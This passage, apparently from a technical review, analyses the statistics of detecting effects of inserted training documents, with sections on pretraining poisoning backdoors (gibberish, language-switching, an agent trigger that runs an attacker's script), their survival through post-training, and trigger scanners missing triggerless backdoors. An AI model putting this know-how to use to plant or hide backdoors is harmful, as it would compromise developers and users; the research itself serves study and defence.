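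Few studies repeat a training run with different seeds, mostly because of the cost. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tests 104 combinations of models and fine-tuning datasets for harmful side effects of fine-tuning, but uses only one seed for each because of computing costs. According to *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), repeated seeds are uncommon in pretraining comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) is an exception, with ten 7-billion-parameter models that differ only in their starting weights and each took about 15,000 hours on an A100 processor to train. They had not been released when van der Wal and colleagues wrote, so other researchers could not test the models' dispositions.

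*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) uses a baseline that requires less compute. It continues training a model for 2,000 steps on unaltered text, measures the behaviour every 100 steps, and checks whether the inserted text changes the score by more than the score varies across those measurements. This is useful for short stages of continued training, but it probably understates the variation between full pretraining runs because all 20 measurements come from one model with one training history.

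### How many runs a small shift requires

Suppose an experiment has n independent runs with the documents and n without, and the test is long enough for sampling variance to be negligible. As before, the difference between the two groups' averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n).

Researchers usually declare a shift when the difference is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero. If there is no shift, this rule gives a false alarm 5% of the time. A true shift of exactly 1.96 standard deviations would pass only half the time, because chance is as likely to reduce the measured difference as to increase it. For an 80% chance of passing, the true shift δ has to be another 0.84 standard deviations larger:

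δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of runs per arm:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ²

With the illustrative σ of 2 points, detecting a 1-point shift requires 63 runs per arm. Halving the shift quadruples the number of runs, so detecting a half-point shift requires 251. With the σ of 3.44 points that Chang and colleagues measured, detecting a 1-point shift would require 186.

The first of these equations also gives the minimum detectable effect of an experiment whose size is already settled. For three runs per arm and a σ of 2 points, it gives 4.6 points, which is too low because the equation treats σ as known. In practice, researchers must estimate σ from the six scores, and a t-test, which allows for errors in that estimate, raises the minimum to about 6 points. With a σ of 3.44 points, the minimum would be more than 10. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), a study of reinforcement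 learning, bases no claim on a difference smaller than its minimum detectable effect, which is about 3 points when the variance between two control seeds is included. The study's published error ranges leave out that variance and cover only the choice of test problems.

Small experiments also tend to overstate the size of any significant shift they find. With three runs per arm and a σ of 2 points, a difference typically has to exceed 4.5 points to count as significant. If the true shift is 1 point, the few experiments that find a significant shift will mostly overestimate it by more than a factor of four.

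A developer with only one finished model can't detect shifts as small as either formula suggests. If the developer trains n control models without the suspect documents and compares their average with the finished model, the difference has a standard deviation of σ√(1 + 1/n), which stays above σ however large n is. With a σ of 2 points, the minimum detectable effect can't be smaller than 5.6 points. To detect a 1-point shift, the developer also has to train more models *with* the documents.

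At 6.9 billion parameters, the 126 runs in two arms of 63 would take about 2.5 million H100 hours, based on the compute Tice and colleagues used to train their models. The experiment is more feasible with small models. Graf and colleagues trained their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, in about nine hours on four computers. If each computer had the usual eight H100 processors, 126 such runs would take about 36,000 H100 hours, less than two runs of the larger model. Researchers would still have to argue that a result from small models holds for large ones.

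### Pairing runs

Pairing can reduce the number of runs a great deal. The experimenter trains one model with the documents and one without for each seed, keeps everything else the same, and averages the differences within the pairs. Any effect of the seed that is common to both models then cancels. If the scores of paired runs have a correlation of ρ, the difference within a pair has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ), and the required number of pairs is

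n = 2(1 − ρ)(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ²

For a 1-point shift with a σ of 2 points, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the number of pairs needed from 63 to 7. A t-test needs about 9, because the estimate of the spread is uncertain with so few pairs. This correction is large in very small experiments. The paired comparisons in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) use a threshold of 2.571 with six pairs and 4.303 with three, instead of 1.96.

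At a correlation of 0.5, the requirement is 32 pairs, and with no correlation, pairing doesn't help. Pairing can help in practice. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a short warm-up on artificial symbol sequences improves later pretraining. For 3-billion-parameter models, the average benchmark score without the warm-up varied by 0.5 points across three seeds, while the improvement from the warm-up, measured within each seed, varied by only 0.2.

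In other experiments, pairing helps much less. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) lists the losses of twelve pairs of models that share a seed, with one model repeating its data 8 times and the other 16. These losses give a correlation of about 0.36 between paired models, which would reduce the number of pairs needed only from 63 to 40. But the models in each pair differed far more in their training than two runs that differ in a few hundred documents. Only insertion experiments can show whether runs that differ so little stay closely correlated to the end of training.

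### The 3-point company preference

The smallest shift that Graf and colleagues found before instruction tuning, 3.0 points in their smallest model, illustrates these formulas. Each experiment covered one pair of companies, so the figure is an average over separately trained models, each tested on 20 statements. If each statement is scored as a yes or a no, a score near 55% on 60 statements has a sampling standard deviation of 6.4 points, more than twice the shift.

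That is probably too pessimistic. A score of 55.3% doesn't correspond to a whole number of statements out of 60, so the scoring may be finer than a simple count. More importantly, the models with and without the inserted passages were tested on the same statements. Some statements lead almost any model to favour one company, for example because of their wording, and this effect cancels out when the models are compared.

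The clean models give a better estimate of the remaining noise. At the five sizes they scored 55.3, 53.2, 53.3, 52.1 and 52.5%, a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Model size may explain part of this variation, and five values could also understate the true spread. If the 1.2-point figure is right, the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of 1.7 points, and the experiment's minimum detectable effect is about 5 points. The 3.0-point shift is smaller than that, so on its own it could easily be chance. The shifts of about 11 points in the two largest models, at the same share of inserted text, are well above the minimum.

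This calculation covers only the 60 statements in the test. The passages might have changed the models' answers to these statements but hardly affected their answers to others about the same companies. Settling this would require more statements rather than more seeds.

### Designing the experiment

The arm without the documents should contain placebo documents, which match the inserted ones in length, style and topic but lack the property under test. For the developer's 300 documents, in which AI systems lie to their operators, the placebos could be the same stories with honest AI systems. A third arm with ordinary web text in place of either set would also be useful. Comparing the first two arms then shows the effect of the lying, and comparing the placebo arm with the web-text arm shows the effect of training on text about AI systems at all. The improvement in chat scores that OpenAI saw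 with both kinds of document may be due to the second effect.

Yamaguchi and colleagues used a control of this type. Their warm-up on artificial sequences improved average benchmark scores by 0.8 to 1.4 points, depending on model size. Because the warm-up also added training, they gave other models the same number of extra steps on ordinary text. Those models' scores changed by between −0.2 and +0.4 points, so the extra training is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

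Every arm needs several seeds, and they should cover post-training as well as pretraining if the question is about the finished assistant. Many seeds in one arm can't make up for a single run in another, as the developer's case shows. The experimenters also have to decide how to handle failed runs before they see the scores. Otherwise, they can accidentally create or remove a shift of several points by discarding a run that seems odd.

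Researchers should also settle the test's prompts, its scoring and the stage of training at which they will run it before anyone sees a result. Speck and Shepard, for example, decided in advance on their main measure, their main comparison and how they would handle multiple tests. It is also worth checking the test beforehand, because repetition doesn't expose an error that affects every run alike. In the Greek experiment, all 12 fine-tuned models appeared to have lost 3.0 points of common-sense ability. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked the same questions with a restricted answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points.

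Finally, developers rarely know which disposition a set of documents might have changed, so they are likely to test many. If they test 20 independent dispositions and none has shifted, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual threshold is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 20 tests, this raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.02 standard deviations and the number of runs per arm for a 1-point shift from 63 to 120. A developer with a particular worry can avoid most of these extra runs by naming one disposition in advance, keeping the usual threshold for it, and treating any other apparent shift as a reason for a second experiment.

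## Why a triggered backdoor is easier to measure

Detecting a 1-point shift in a disposition can take more than 60 training runs per arm. Souly and colleagues needed only three runs per setting to show that 250 documents can plant a backdoor. They could detect the effect of so few documents because a known trigger allows comparisons that can't be made for a general disposition.

### Seventy-two models

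The October 2025 study covers models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 documents and used three seeds per document count, for a total of 72 models.

The researchers tested each model by having it continue 300 ordinary pieces of text, with and without the trigger phrase at the end, and measuring the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is. A value of 50 means that each token was, on average, about as hard to predict as a pick from 50 equally likely ones. Gibberish has a higher perplexity than fluent text. The researchers counted a backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

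At every model size, the backdoor failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. In Anthropic's published charts, perplexity for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models stays below about 30 without the trigger throughout training, but reaches 450 to 600 with the trigger after the models have seen 200 to 300 of the documents. The 600-million-parameter model responded to the trigger after roughly the same number of documents whether it trained on half, all or double the usual amount of other text.

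A second experiment used a different behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. The researchers resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and varied the share of inserted text between 0.1% and 5%. Again, the success rate depended mainly on how many inserted examples the model had seen, and hardly on their share.

### The model as its own control

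A tester who knows the trigger can run the same prompts through the same model twice, once with the trigger and once without it. In the notation used for the disposition shift, the backdoor effect in one model is

B(C + D, s, with trigger) − B(C + D, s, without trigger)

Both scores come from one trained model, so if its seed made it unusually blunt or error-prone, that affects both scores and largely cancels. Measuring the disposition shift requires B(C, s), which takes another training run, whereas the second backdoor score only requires leaving a phrase out of the prompt.

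A weakness of this comparison is that a strange phrase might disturb any model. Souly and colleagues therefore tested a phrase that resembled the trigger, much as placebo documents resemble the inserted ones. Another check is to give the trigger to a model trained on clean text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained as agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The inserted pretraining documents linked a trigger to a command that runs an attacker's script. One trigger was an unusual string of characters, and the other was any file path containing a certain company's name. Agents trained without these documents never produced the command, with or without a trigger.

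The strength of a backdoor still varies from run to run, because it depends on the seed. When the inserted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, Hu and colleagues trained three seeds at each model size. They gave each agent about 1,000 prompts, with 32 attempts at each, and counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if at least one attempt contained the command. For the 1.7-billion-parameter agents and the file-path trigger, the success rate after all post-training averaged 52%, but was 24% with one seed and 84% with another. That implies a standard deviation of about 30 points, far more than the 3.44 points that Chang and colleagues measured for jailbreak failures.

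The average strength of this backdoor is therefore quite uncertain, but the backdoor clearly exists, since even the weakest of the three agents ran the script on a quarter of the prompts and clean agents never did. A developer with a single model can also measure the backdoor's strength in that model, which is often more urgent than estimating the average.

### A rare behaviour stands out

Text generators almost never output random symbols, and agents almost never fetch a script from one particular address, so even a few cases are strong evidence of a backdoor.

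Hu and colleagues tested this with much lower doses in the 4-billion-parameter agent, using the unusual string as the trigger and one seed per dose. After post-training, the agent pretrained with 50,000 of the documents produced the command on 0.8% of the prompts, and the agent pretrained with 2,500 did so on 1.4%. Neither produced it on the same tasks without the trigger. These rates still count a prompt if any of its 32 attempts succeeded. Only 0.04% and 0.07% of the individual answers, respectively, contained the command.

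A rate of 1.4% is only 14 of the 1,000 prompts. But if the trigger made no difference, each of those 14 cases would have been equally likely to occur without it, and the chance of all 14 occurring with it would be about 1 in 16,000. If the documents had instead raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 46.4%, the same 1.4-point increase could not be distinguished from sampling noise. With 1,000 separate prompts for each of two models, the difference between their scores has a sampling standard deviation of 2.2 points, even before accounting for any differences between seeds.

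The background rate is sometimes above zero. In agents with the full 0.1% dose, up to 1.0% of prompts without the trigger produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. The two low doses don't give a usable dose curve because the smaller one had the larger effect, which Hu and colleagues attribute to having only one seed per dose. The two low-dose agents ranked in the same order (0.4% and 1.7%) on a second set of prompts with the trigger in a different position, so the difference probably comes from training and not from the choice of prompts.

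The low background rate also makes negative results more informative. In five runs with 250 documents, covering all three sizes and both triggers, no agent produced the command after post-training. Zero cases in about 1,000 prompts means the true rate for that agent is probably below 0.3%. An experiment on a disposition with three runs per arm can find no effect without ruling out a shift of several points. Each of the five runs used a single seed, though, so another seed might have produced a weak backdoor.

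### The tester knows where to look

Anyone who has planted a backdoor knows which phrase to put in the prompt and which behaviour to expect. They need to run only one test, so they can use the ordinary significance threshold, while a developer who checks 20 dispositions needs a stricter one.

Scoring is also simpler. Hu and colleagues used a program to search each answer for the command, then had a language model check a sample of the matches. The model judged that 94 to 98% of them, depending on the trigger, would have downloaded and run the script. Judging whether an answer is a refusal, or slightly more deceptive than another, is much less reliable. For example, the classifier that Chang and colleagues used nearly doubled the apparent rate of jailbreak failures.

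### No other text competes with the documents

Besides making a backdoor easier to test for, a rare trigger makes its effect larger, because nothing else in the corpus trains the model on what should follow the trigger.

A counting model illustrates this. Suppose a language model kept a tally of what followed each cue in its training text, and predicted each outcome according to its share of the tally. If there are n earlier examples and a share p of them have a certain outcome, adding m more examples with that outcome changes the share to

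(p × n + m) / (n + m)

If a trigger occurs nowhere else in the corpus, n is zero and the share is 100% for any m. For a common subject, the corpus already contains many examples, so adding a few hundred changes the share little. Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 documents about how AI systems treat their operators, and 10% of them are unfavourable. Adding 250 unfavourable documents raises the share to 10,250 out of 100,250, or about 10.2%. The table shows cases in between, and assumes a share of 10% before the addition wherever there are earlier examples.

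| Earlier examples | Share after adding 250 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 250 | 55% |
| 2,500 | 18.2% |
| 25,000 | 10.9% |
| 100,000 | 10.2% |

Detecting the shift of 0.22 percentage points in the last row would take about 1,250 unpaired runs per arm if scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. The rows in between also matter, because a cue doesn't have to be a meaningless string. A little-known company or an unusual job title might have only a few hundred earlier mentions, so 250 documents could have a large effect.

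The same model may explain why the number of documents needed for a backdoor barely depends on the size of the corpus. More web text adds examples of common subjects but none of the trigger. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger. They mixed the inserted examples into 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 ordinary ones, and in all three cases the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 inserted examples.

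### Where training departs from counting

In Anthropic's charts, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models respond normally to the trigger until they have seen about 100 to 125 of the inserted documents, and then their responses change steeply. This is close to the threshold curve described earlier, whereas a pure counter would produce gibberish after a single document. Dispositions may not have such a threshold, since the company preferences that Graf and colleagues measured had already moved at low doses.

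In the language-switching experiment, the model needed more inserted examples when many of them fell into the same training batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate weight updates to learn the behaviour, and that packing the examples into fewer batches gives it fewer updates. They saw this effect only when inserted examples made up at least 10% of a batch, a density that a few hundred documents scattered across a web corpus would never reach.

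The size of each weight update also matters, but a tally counts every example equally. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment, cutting the learning rate, which scales each update, to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

Models also forget, even though the number of inserted examples they have seen never falls. When the researchers continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. The backdoor had worked almost every time at the start of the clean training, but how fast it weakened depended on how they had spaced the inserted examples. They had only three such comparisons, so they drew no rule.

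What a model learns about one cue spreads to similar cues. The model trained to switch languages after a trigger phrase sometimes also switched after a similar phrase, although further clean training soon corrected most of these errors. Hu and colleagues' agents responded to file paths that appeared in no inserted document almost as often as to paths that did (92.0% and 92.2% for the largest agents, after supervised fine-tuning). For a disposition, documents about one kind of dishonest AI system might affect answers about other kinds, and existing text about those other kinds might dilute the effect.

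The counting model is least reliable for predicting the size of disposition shifts. It predicts that the same passages have less effect in a larger corpus, which presumably contains more text about the same companies. The effect on company preferences did not clearly shrink in larger corpora, although larger models may have offset this by learning more from each passage. The counting model's predictions are closer to the results of Churina and colleagues, where true and false statements about the same facts competed directly. The 0.22-point shift above therefore illustrates the effect of competition and isn't a forecast for the developer's 300 documents.

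### Triggered and untriggered behaviours in one study

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of behaviour with the same models and post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into chat assistants with supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. (The lead author is not the Zhang of the memorisation study.)

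Three of the behaviours (writing gibberish, repeating the user's prompt, and complying with harmful requests) had a trigger, but the fourth did not. Its inserted conversations favoured one product over a rival in 50 comparisons, and a false answer, such as Europe being larger than Africa, over a true one in another 50. The researchers tested each comparison with ten questions kept out of the training data.

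| Behaviour | Trigger | Lowest share tested | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | 0.0001% | Clear from 0.001% |
| Repeating the prompt | Yes | 0.1% | Yes |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | 0.1% | No |
| Favouring a product or false fact | No | 0.1% | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues tested lower poisoning rates only for the gibberish backdoor, which they chose because it was their most potent attack. Their study therefore doesn't show whether the preferences would have persisted at 0.01% or 0.001%, so it doesn't establish that an untriggered preference needs a hundred times as much text as a gibberish backdoor.

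The effects do differ in size at the dose all four share, 0.1% of the tokens. The trigger produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts, while the preferences shifted by no more than 25 percentage points, judging by the chart's range. That dose was about 100 million tokens, or roughly a million for each of the 100 comparisons if the researchers divided it evenly, which is far more than 300 documents would contain on a single subject.

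The failed backdoor shows that a trigger doesn't make every behaviour easy to plant. Even before safety training, the models could not reliably give coherent answers to harmful requests after the trigger. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this behaviour needs more examples than the others. The documents still had an unintended effect. When the prompt contained the trigger, these models answered very differently from models trained on clean text, often producing nonsense.

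For the preferences, the researchers had to compare each model with another one trained on clean text. They reduced the noise in this comparison by picking the favoured product in each pair at random. A seed that happened to make a model more likely to choose well-known brands would then raise the score in some pairs and lower it in others, and averaging over 50 pairs cancels much of this effect. Experimenters who write their own documents can use the same method, but a developer who discovers stray documents cannot choose the direction in which those documents shift the model's preferences.

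Whether a backdoor survives post-training depends on both the behaviour and the training. Souly and colleagues measured their gibberish backdoor only in base models, which have had no post-training. They did give the language-switching model a stand-in for safety training, which directly opposed the planted behaviour by teaching the model to answer German questions in English. The backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. Zhang and colleagues used chat and safety examples that had nothing to do with gibberish, which may be why their backdoor survived at 0.001%, a dose of about a million tokens. Given these results and the five failed agent runs, the finding that 250 documents are enough applies to simple behaviours in base models, not to finished assistants in general.

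Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors at several doses in their large training runs to learn which ones survive. Because each model is its own control, a single run could test many doses. It would show how well simple associations last through that developer's training, but not how far a few hundred documents move a disposition.

### Finding an unknown trigger

Security researchers usually describe backdoors as especially hard to detect, and they are right when the auditor doesn't know the trigger. Without the trigger, Zhang and colleagues' gibberish models wrote text whose perplexity was indistinguishable from that of clean models. Souly and colleagues ran a backdoored model on eight standard benchmarks, and every score was within 1 percentage point of the original model's.

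Trying every possible trigger is infeasible. Hu and colleagues' models have a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, which allows about 3.5 quadrillion three-token sequences. Testing a million of them per second would take 110 years, and a trigger can also be longer, or be a topic or a style.

Auditors therefore look for clues in the model itself. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner samples text from a suspect model, which may include memorised training examples. It then picks out recurring strings and checks whether they change the model's behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed backdoor response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

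The scanner did less well on other backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that show an obsession with a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts sampled from this model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, ran the scanner on four models with an explicit trigger, and it flagged two.

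They also ran the scanner on 18 models fine-tuned to insert certain content, such as a name, whenever they did a particular type of task. No special phrase activated this behaviour. The scanner flagged none of the 18, and their median suspicion score was slightly lower than that of eight clean models (0.14 against 0.17). Text sampled from all 18 contained fragments of the planted content, but the scanner looks for a trigger, and these models had none. A better trigger scanner would have the same problem, both with these models and with a diffuse disposition shift, which also has no trigger.

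An auditor looking for an unknown trigger can make progress by trying more prompts or better clues on a single finished model. Finding one trigger that works can be enough to confirm the backdoor, because anyone can then repeat the prompt with and without the trigger phrase. However, an unsuccessful search is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

A diffuse shift affects ordinary prompts, so there is no hidden trigger to find. Measuring it is a statistical problem, because any relevant test will include the shift's effect mixed with everything else that shaped the model's answers. Separating out the documents' effect requires training more models or estimating how those models would have answered.

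The developer with 300 stray documents can search them for unusual phrases that recur, which an auditor without the documents can't do. The developer can then test the finished model with and without each phrase, which requires no training. This could expose a backdoor if the AI systems in the documents lie only after a distinctive phrase. If they lie in many kinds of everyday situations, there is no phrase to leave out, and the developer has to compare the model with models that never saw the documents.

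## What insertion experiments have measured

Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 compared models trained with and without small doses of inserted text. The experiments could detect traces of documents that a model had seen only once, but the design that made this possible doesn't work for detecting a disposition.

### How a twin run is made

A twin run is a control run with the same seed and data order as the run under study, but without the inserted documents. The experimenters first work out which text fills each position in the training sequence. In the run under study, they replace the text at a few positions with the new documents, so both runs process the same number of tokens. They change nothing else and train both models to the end.

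Speck and Shepard compared the most closely matched models. For each seed, they trained four models across two machines and computed a digital fingerprint of each model's weights just before the inserted text appeared. The four fingerprints matched for every seed, so only the inserted text can have caused the later differences.

Reusing a public training run as the twin is cheaper, because researchers then train only one new model. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) makes this possible by publishing the data, code and many checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) for its OLMo 2 models. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the midtraining of the smallest one, OLMo 2 1B, with some of the text replaced. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Sebastian Bordt and Martin Pawelczyk repeated the first 210 billion tokens of the same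 model's pretraining, also with some of the text replaced.

A comparison model trained by another group matches in its data but not in every calculation. Banaei and colleagues used 16 graphics processors, while AI2 had used 256, and they ran different software for part of the network. The resulting rounding differences made the two runs diverge from the first step.

### One passage in 2.5 billion tokens

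Speck and Shepard tested a single passage that appeared once in each model's training data. They trained 32 copies of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from random weights, each on 2.5 billion tokens of web text over 9,536 steps. The passage was 194 tokens long, about one in every 13 million training tokens, and appeared at step 200, when the learning rate first reached its peak.

The 32 runs cover eight seeds with four conditions each. For each seed, one model's training data included a true account of Jimmie Nicol, who stood in for Ringo Starr on a Beatles tour in 1964. A second model's data included a similar account of an invented Beatles pianist, Gizmo Harrington. A third model's data included random characters, and the twin's data was unchanged.

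Each passage sat in the middle of a fixed 1,024-token stretch of text. The training data for a model with a passage therefore differed from its twin's across the whole stretch, whereas the data for the Nicol and Harrington models differed only in the 194 tokens. So Speck and Shepard measured learning by comparing those two models on each passage, with each passage serving as the placebo for the other.

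Fifty steps after the insertion, the models trained on the Harrington passage predicted it better than the models trained on the Nicol passage did, by 0.039 nats per token. The Nicol models predicted the Nicol passage better, by 0.044 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of log-likelihood under natural logarithms. A gain of 0.039 nats makes each token about 4% more probable on average.) Both differences appeared in all eight seeds.

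At the end of training, the advantages were +0.0095 and −0.0093 nats, and neither differed significantly from zero. The minimum detectable effects were 0.025 nats for the Harrington passage and 0.079 for the Nicol passage. If the Harrington advantage had stayed at 0.039 nats, the experiment would very probably have detected it, so this passage provides firm evidence of forgetting. The Nicol passage does not, because its advantage started below the minimum detectable effect and the experiment could easily have missed it even if it had not faded.

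Comparing the models with their twins would have given a misleading answer. At the end of training, the largest difference between them was 0.052 nats, on a passage the model had never read, and it appeared in all eight seeds. Speck and Shepard attribute it to drift that all models with inserted text share. Those models had also read the 830 tokens around the passage, while the twins had not, which may partly explain the difference.

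### Far apart in weights, close in predictions

The passage left a large difference in the weights even though its content had faded. Speck and Shepard measured the straight-line distance between the final weights of each model and its twin. On average, this distance was 44.1% of the distance between twins with different seeds.

They also measured the loss barrier between two models. They blended the models' weights in 21 proportions, from all of one to all of the other, and measured each blend's prediction error on unseen text. The barrier is the largest amount by which a blend's error exceeds a straight line between the errors of the two original models. It was 4.93 nats for models trained from different seeds, so a blend of two working models hardly worked. The barrier between a model and its twin was 0.148 nats, 3.0% as much.

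These figures differ so much because a network's internal units can be rearranged without changing its output. Each seed leads to a different arrangement, so models from two seeds can do nearly the same calculations with very different weights, and blending them mixes unrelated units. A model and its twin start with the same arrangement and mostly keep it, so their blends still work even after the weights have moved a long way. The 3.0% also needs some caution because prediction error has an upper limit, which caps the barrier between seeds.

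The distance also didn't depend on the content of the inserted text. Random characters moved the weights as far as the Nicol and Harrington passages did, to within about 2%. The distance was tiny 50 steps after the insertion, when the models demonstrably remembered the passage. It reached 92% of its final value by the middle of training. The difference in prediction error between a model and its twin grew similarly at first, from about 0.00007 nats on the same batch ten steps after the insertion to about 0.01 by step 300.

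A twin removes the differences that exist at the start of training, but not those that grow from substituting documents, whatever the documents contain. If a developer trained one twin and it picked the harmful action 1 point less often, the cause might be the documents' content or the mere change of text. The developer would still need several seeds and placebo documents to tell which.

Pairing runs by seed barely reduced the noise in comparisons of loss barriers. The difference between the Nicol and Harrington barriers had a standard deviation of 0.0277 across seeds, compared with the 0.0286 expected if the barriers were uncorrelated. This may be because each barrier is already measured relative to the twin, which could cancel much of what the models share. Ordinary behaviour scores could be more strongly correlated between runs with the same seed, in which case pairing would help more.

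### Thousands of coin flips in one run

Banaei and colleagues studied whether it is possible to tell that a document was in the training data. They collected 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The documents in each pair came from the same type of source, had similar lengths, and were similarly difficult for the model before the experiment. The researchers chose one document from each pair by coin flip to replace part of the 50 billion tokens of midtraining text. The inserted documents, including some repeated copies, made up 0.135% of the text.

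For each document d, the researchers calculated a gain:

gain(d) = L(d, model with insertions) − L(d, twin)

where L is the average log-likelihood per token. They then subtracted the gain of the held-out document in each pair from the gain of the inserted one. The main analysis covers 4,832 pairs in which the model saw the inserted document once. The researchers had also searched the released training data to check that neither document had appeared there before.

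One exposure added an average of 0.0221 nats per token (standard error 0.0004), making each token about 2% more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs.

The differences between pairs had a standard deviation of 0.0309 nats, which is more than the average effect. With this spread, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.0309² / 0.0221² ≈ 12.1

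or 13 after rounding up. (The threshold is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because the test looks only for an increase.) So 13 pairs are enough to show that a model trained on a collection of documents, provided that suitable partners exist for comparison.

The same spread makes a single document hard to identify. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of the documents that were not inserted catches only 3.8% of those that were. Short StackExchange posts were an exception, and a threshold set only for them caught 52%. A document's trace also grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.023 nats for one copy of a paper to 0.726 nats for 32. Most papers became identifiable between four and eight copies.

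Nobody outside a laboratory is likely to have an exact twin of a model, so the researchers also tried weaker comparisons.

| Comparison model | Pairs needed | Inserted documents identified |
|---|---|---|
| Twin | 13 | 3.8% |
| Official run with another seed | 14 | 3.7% |
| Checkpoint from before midtraining | 87 | 1.3% |

A control with another seed was nearly as good as the twin. On documents that neither had seen, two official runs with different seeds differed by 0.0001 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0075 across documents. But both runs started midtraining from the same checkpoint, after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, so the result does not show that a control with a different *pretraining* seed would do as well.

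### One observation per document, one per run

Thirteen pairs of documents are enough to detect a single exposure, while detecting a 1-point disposition shift could take 63 training runs per arm. Exposure was easier to detect because Banaei and colleagues flipped a separate coin for each pair, so one run contained thousands of independent tests of the same effect, and chance differences between documents averaged out.

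Each training run gives one value for a disposition, such as the finished model's rate of harmful choices, and all of the inserted documents contribute to that value together.

Randomly choosing which of the developer's 300 documents to insert would not solve the problem. If the developer flipped a coin for each document and retrained the model with the roughly half selected, it could easily test whether the model predicts the inserted documents better than the others. But the model's rate of harmful choices would reflect all the inserted documents together, and there would be no comparison rate within the same model.

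Banaei and colleagues' experiment also contains an effect that resembles a disposition shift. Held-out arXiv papers became more predictable too, by 0.0421 nats per token compared with the twin. The improvement was 0.0107 nats per token for held-out Wikipedia pages and 0.0066 for StackExchange posts. For an inserted arXiv paper it was about 0.065, of which 0.042 was shared with the held-out arXiv papers and only 0.023 came from seeing that particular paper.

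The most likely explanation is that the model learned something about arXiv papers in general, since they supplied 90% of the inserted tokens. Differences in hardware and software between the two runs may also have contributed. Seed variation alone is an unlikely cause, because the official runs differed so little from each other.

The shared gain interferes with detecting whether a document was in the training data. A test that compared 13 arXiv papers the model had never seen with StackExchange posts wrongly concluded in over 99.9% of trials that the model had trained on the papers. Matching each paper with another arXiv paper solves this because the shared gain cancels within the pair.

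In a disposition study, the shared gain is the effect of interest. The developer wants to know whether documents about lying AI systems changed the model's behaviour in situations that those documents don't describe. Subtracting one document's result from another's in the same run removes any change that affects both. The difference shows that the model remembers a text, but not that its general tendencies have changed.

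Measuring the shared gain requires comparing whole runs, and this experiment has only one run with insertions. The gain was detectable because the dose was large, about 61 million tokens of arXiv papers. The developer's 300 documents contain about 220,000 tokens. If the gain were proportional to the dose, that many arXiv tokens would produce a shared gain of 0.00015 nats, about the same as the average difference between two official seeds.

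Even a model's memory of a document depended partly on the document's format. Banaei and colleagues inserted the LaTeX source of one group of papers. The effect on text extracted from the PDFs of those papers was only about 35% as large as the effect on the LaTeX source, with an interval from 10 to 53%. A disposition test differs from the training text much more than another version of the same paper does.

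Most of the average memory effect survived post-training. Banaei and colleagues put both models through the official supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. After the first stage, 70% of the effect remained, and after the last, 89%. But the ranking of documents by effect changed a lot, and the correlation between the pairs' effects before and after post-training was only 0.32. The company preferences that Graf and colleagues planted shrank much more in tuning, so evidence that a memory survives is only weak evidence that a preference will.

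### When a document appears

In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, documents inserted early in midtraining had a larger initial effect than documents inserted late, but less of it lasted. Documents inserted before update 4,000, out of 23,852, had an effect of 0.084 nats at the next checkpoint, and 21% of it remained at the end. Documents inserted after update 20,000 had an effect of 0.022 nats, and 82% of it remained. Both groups therefore ended up at about 0.018 nats, so timing appears to hardly matter when only the finished model is measured.

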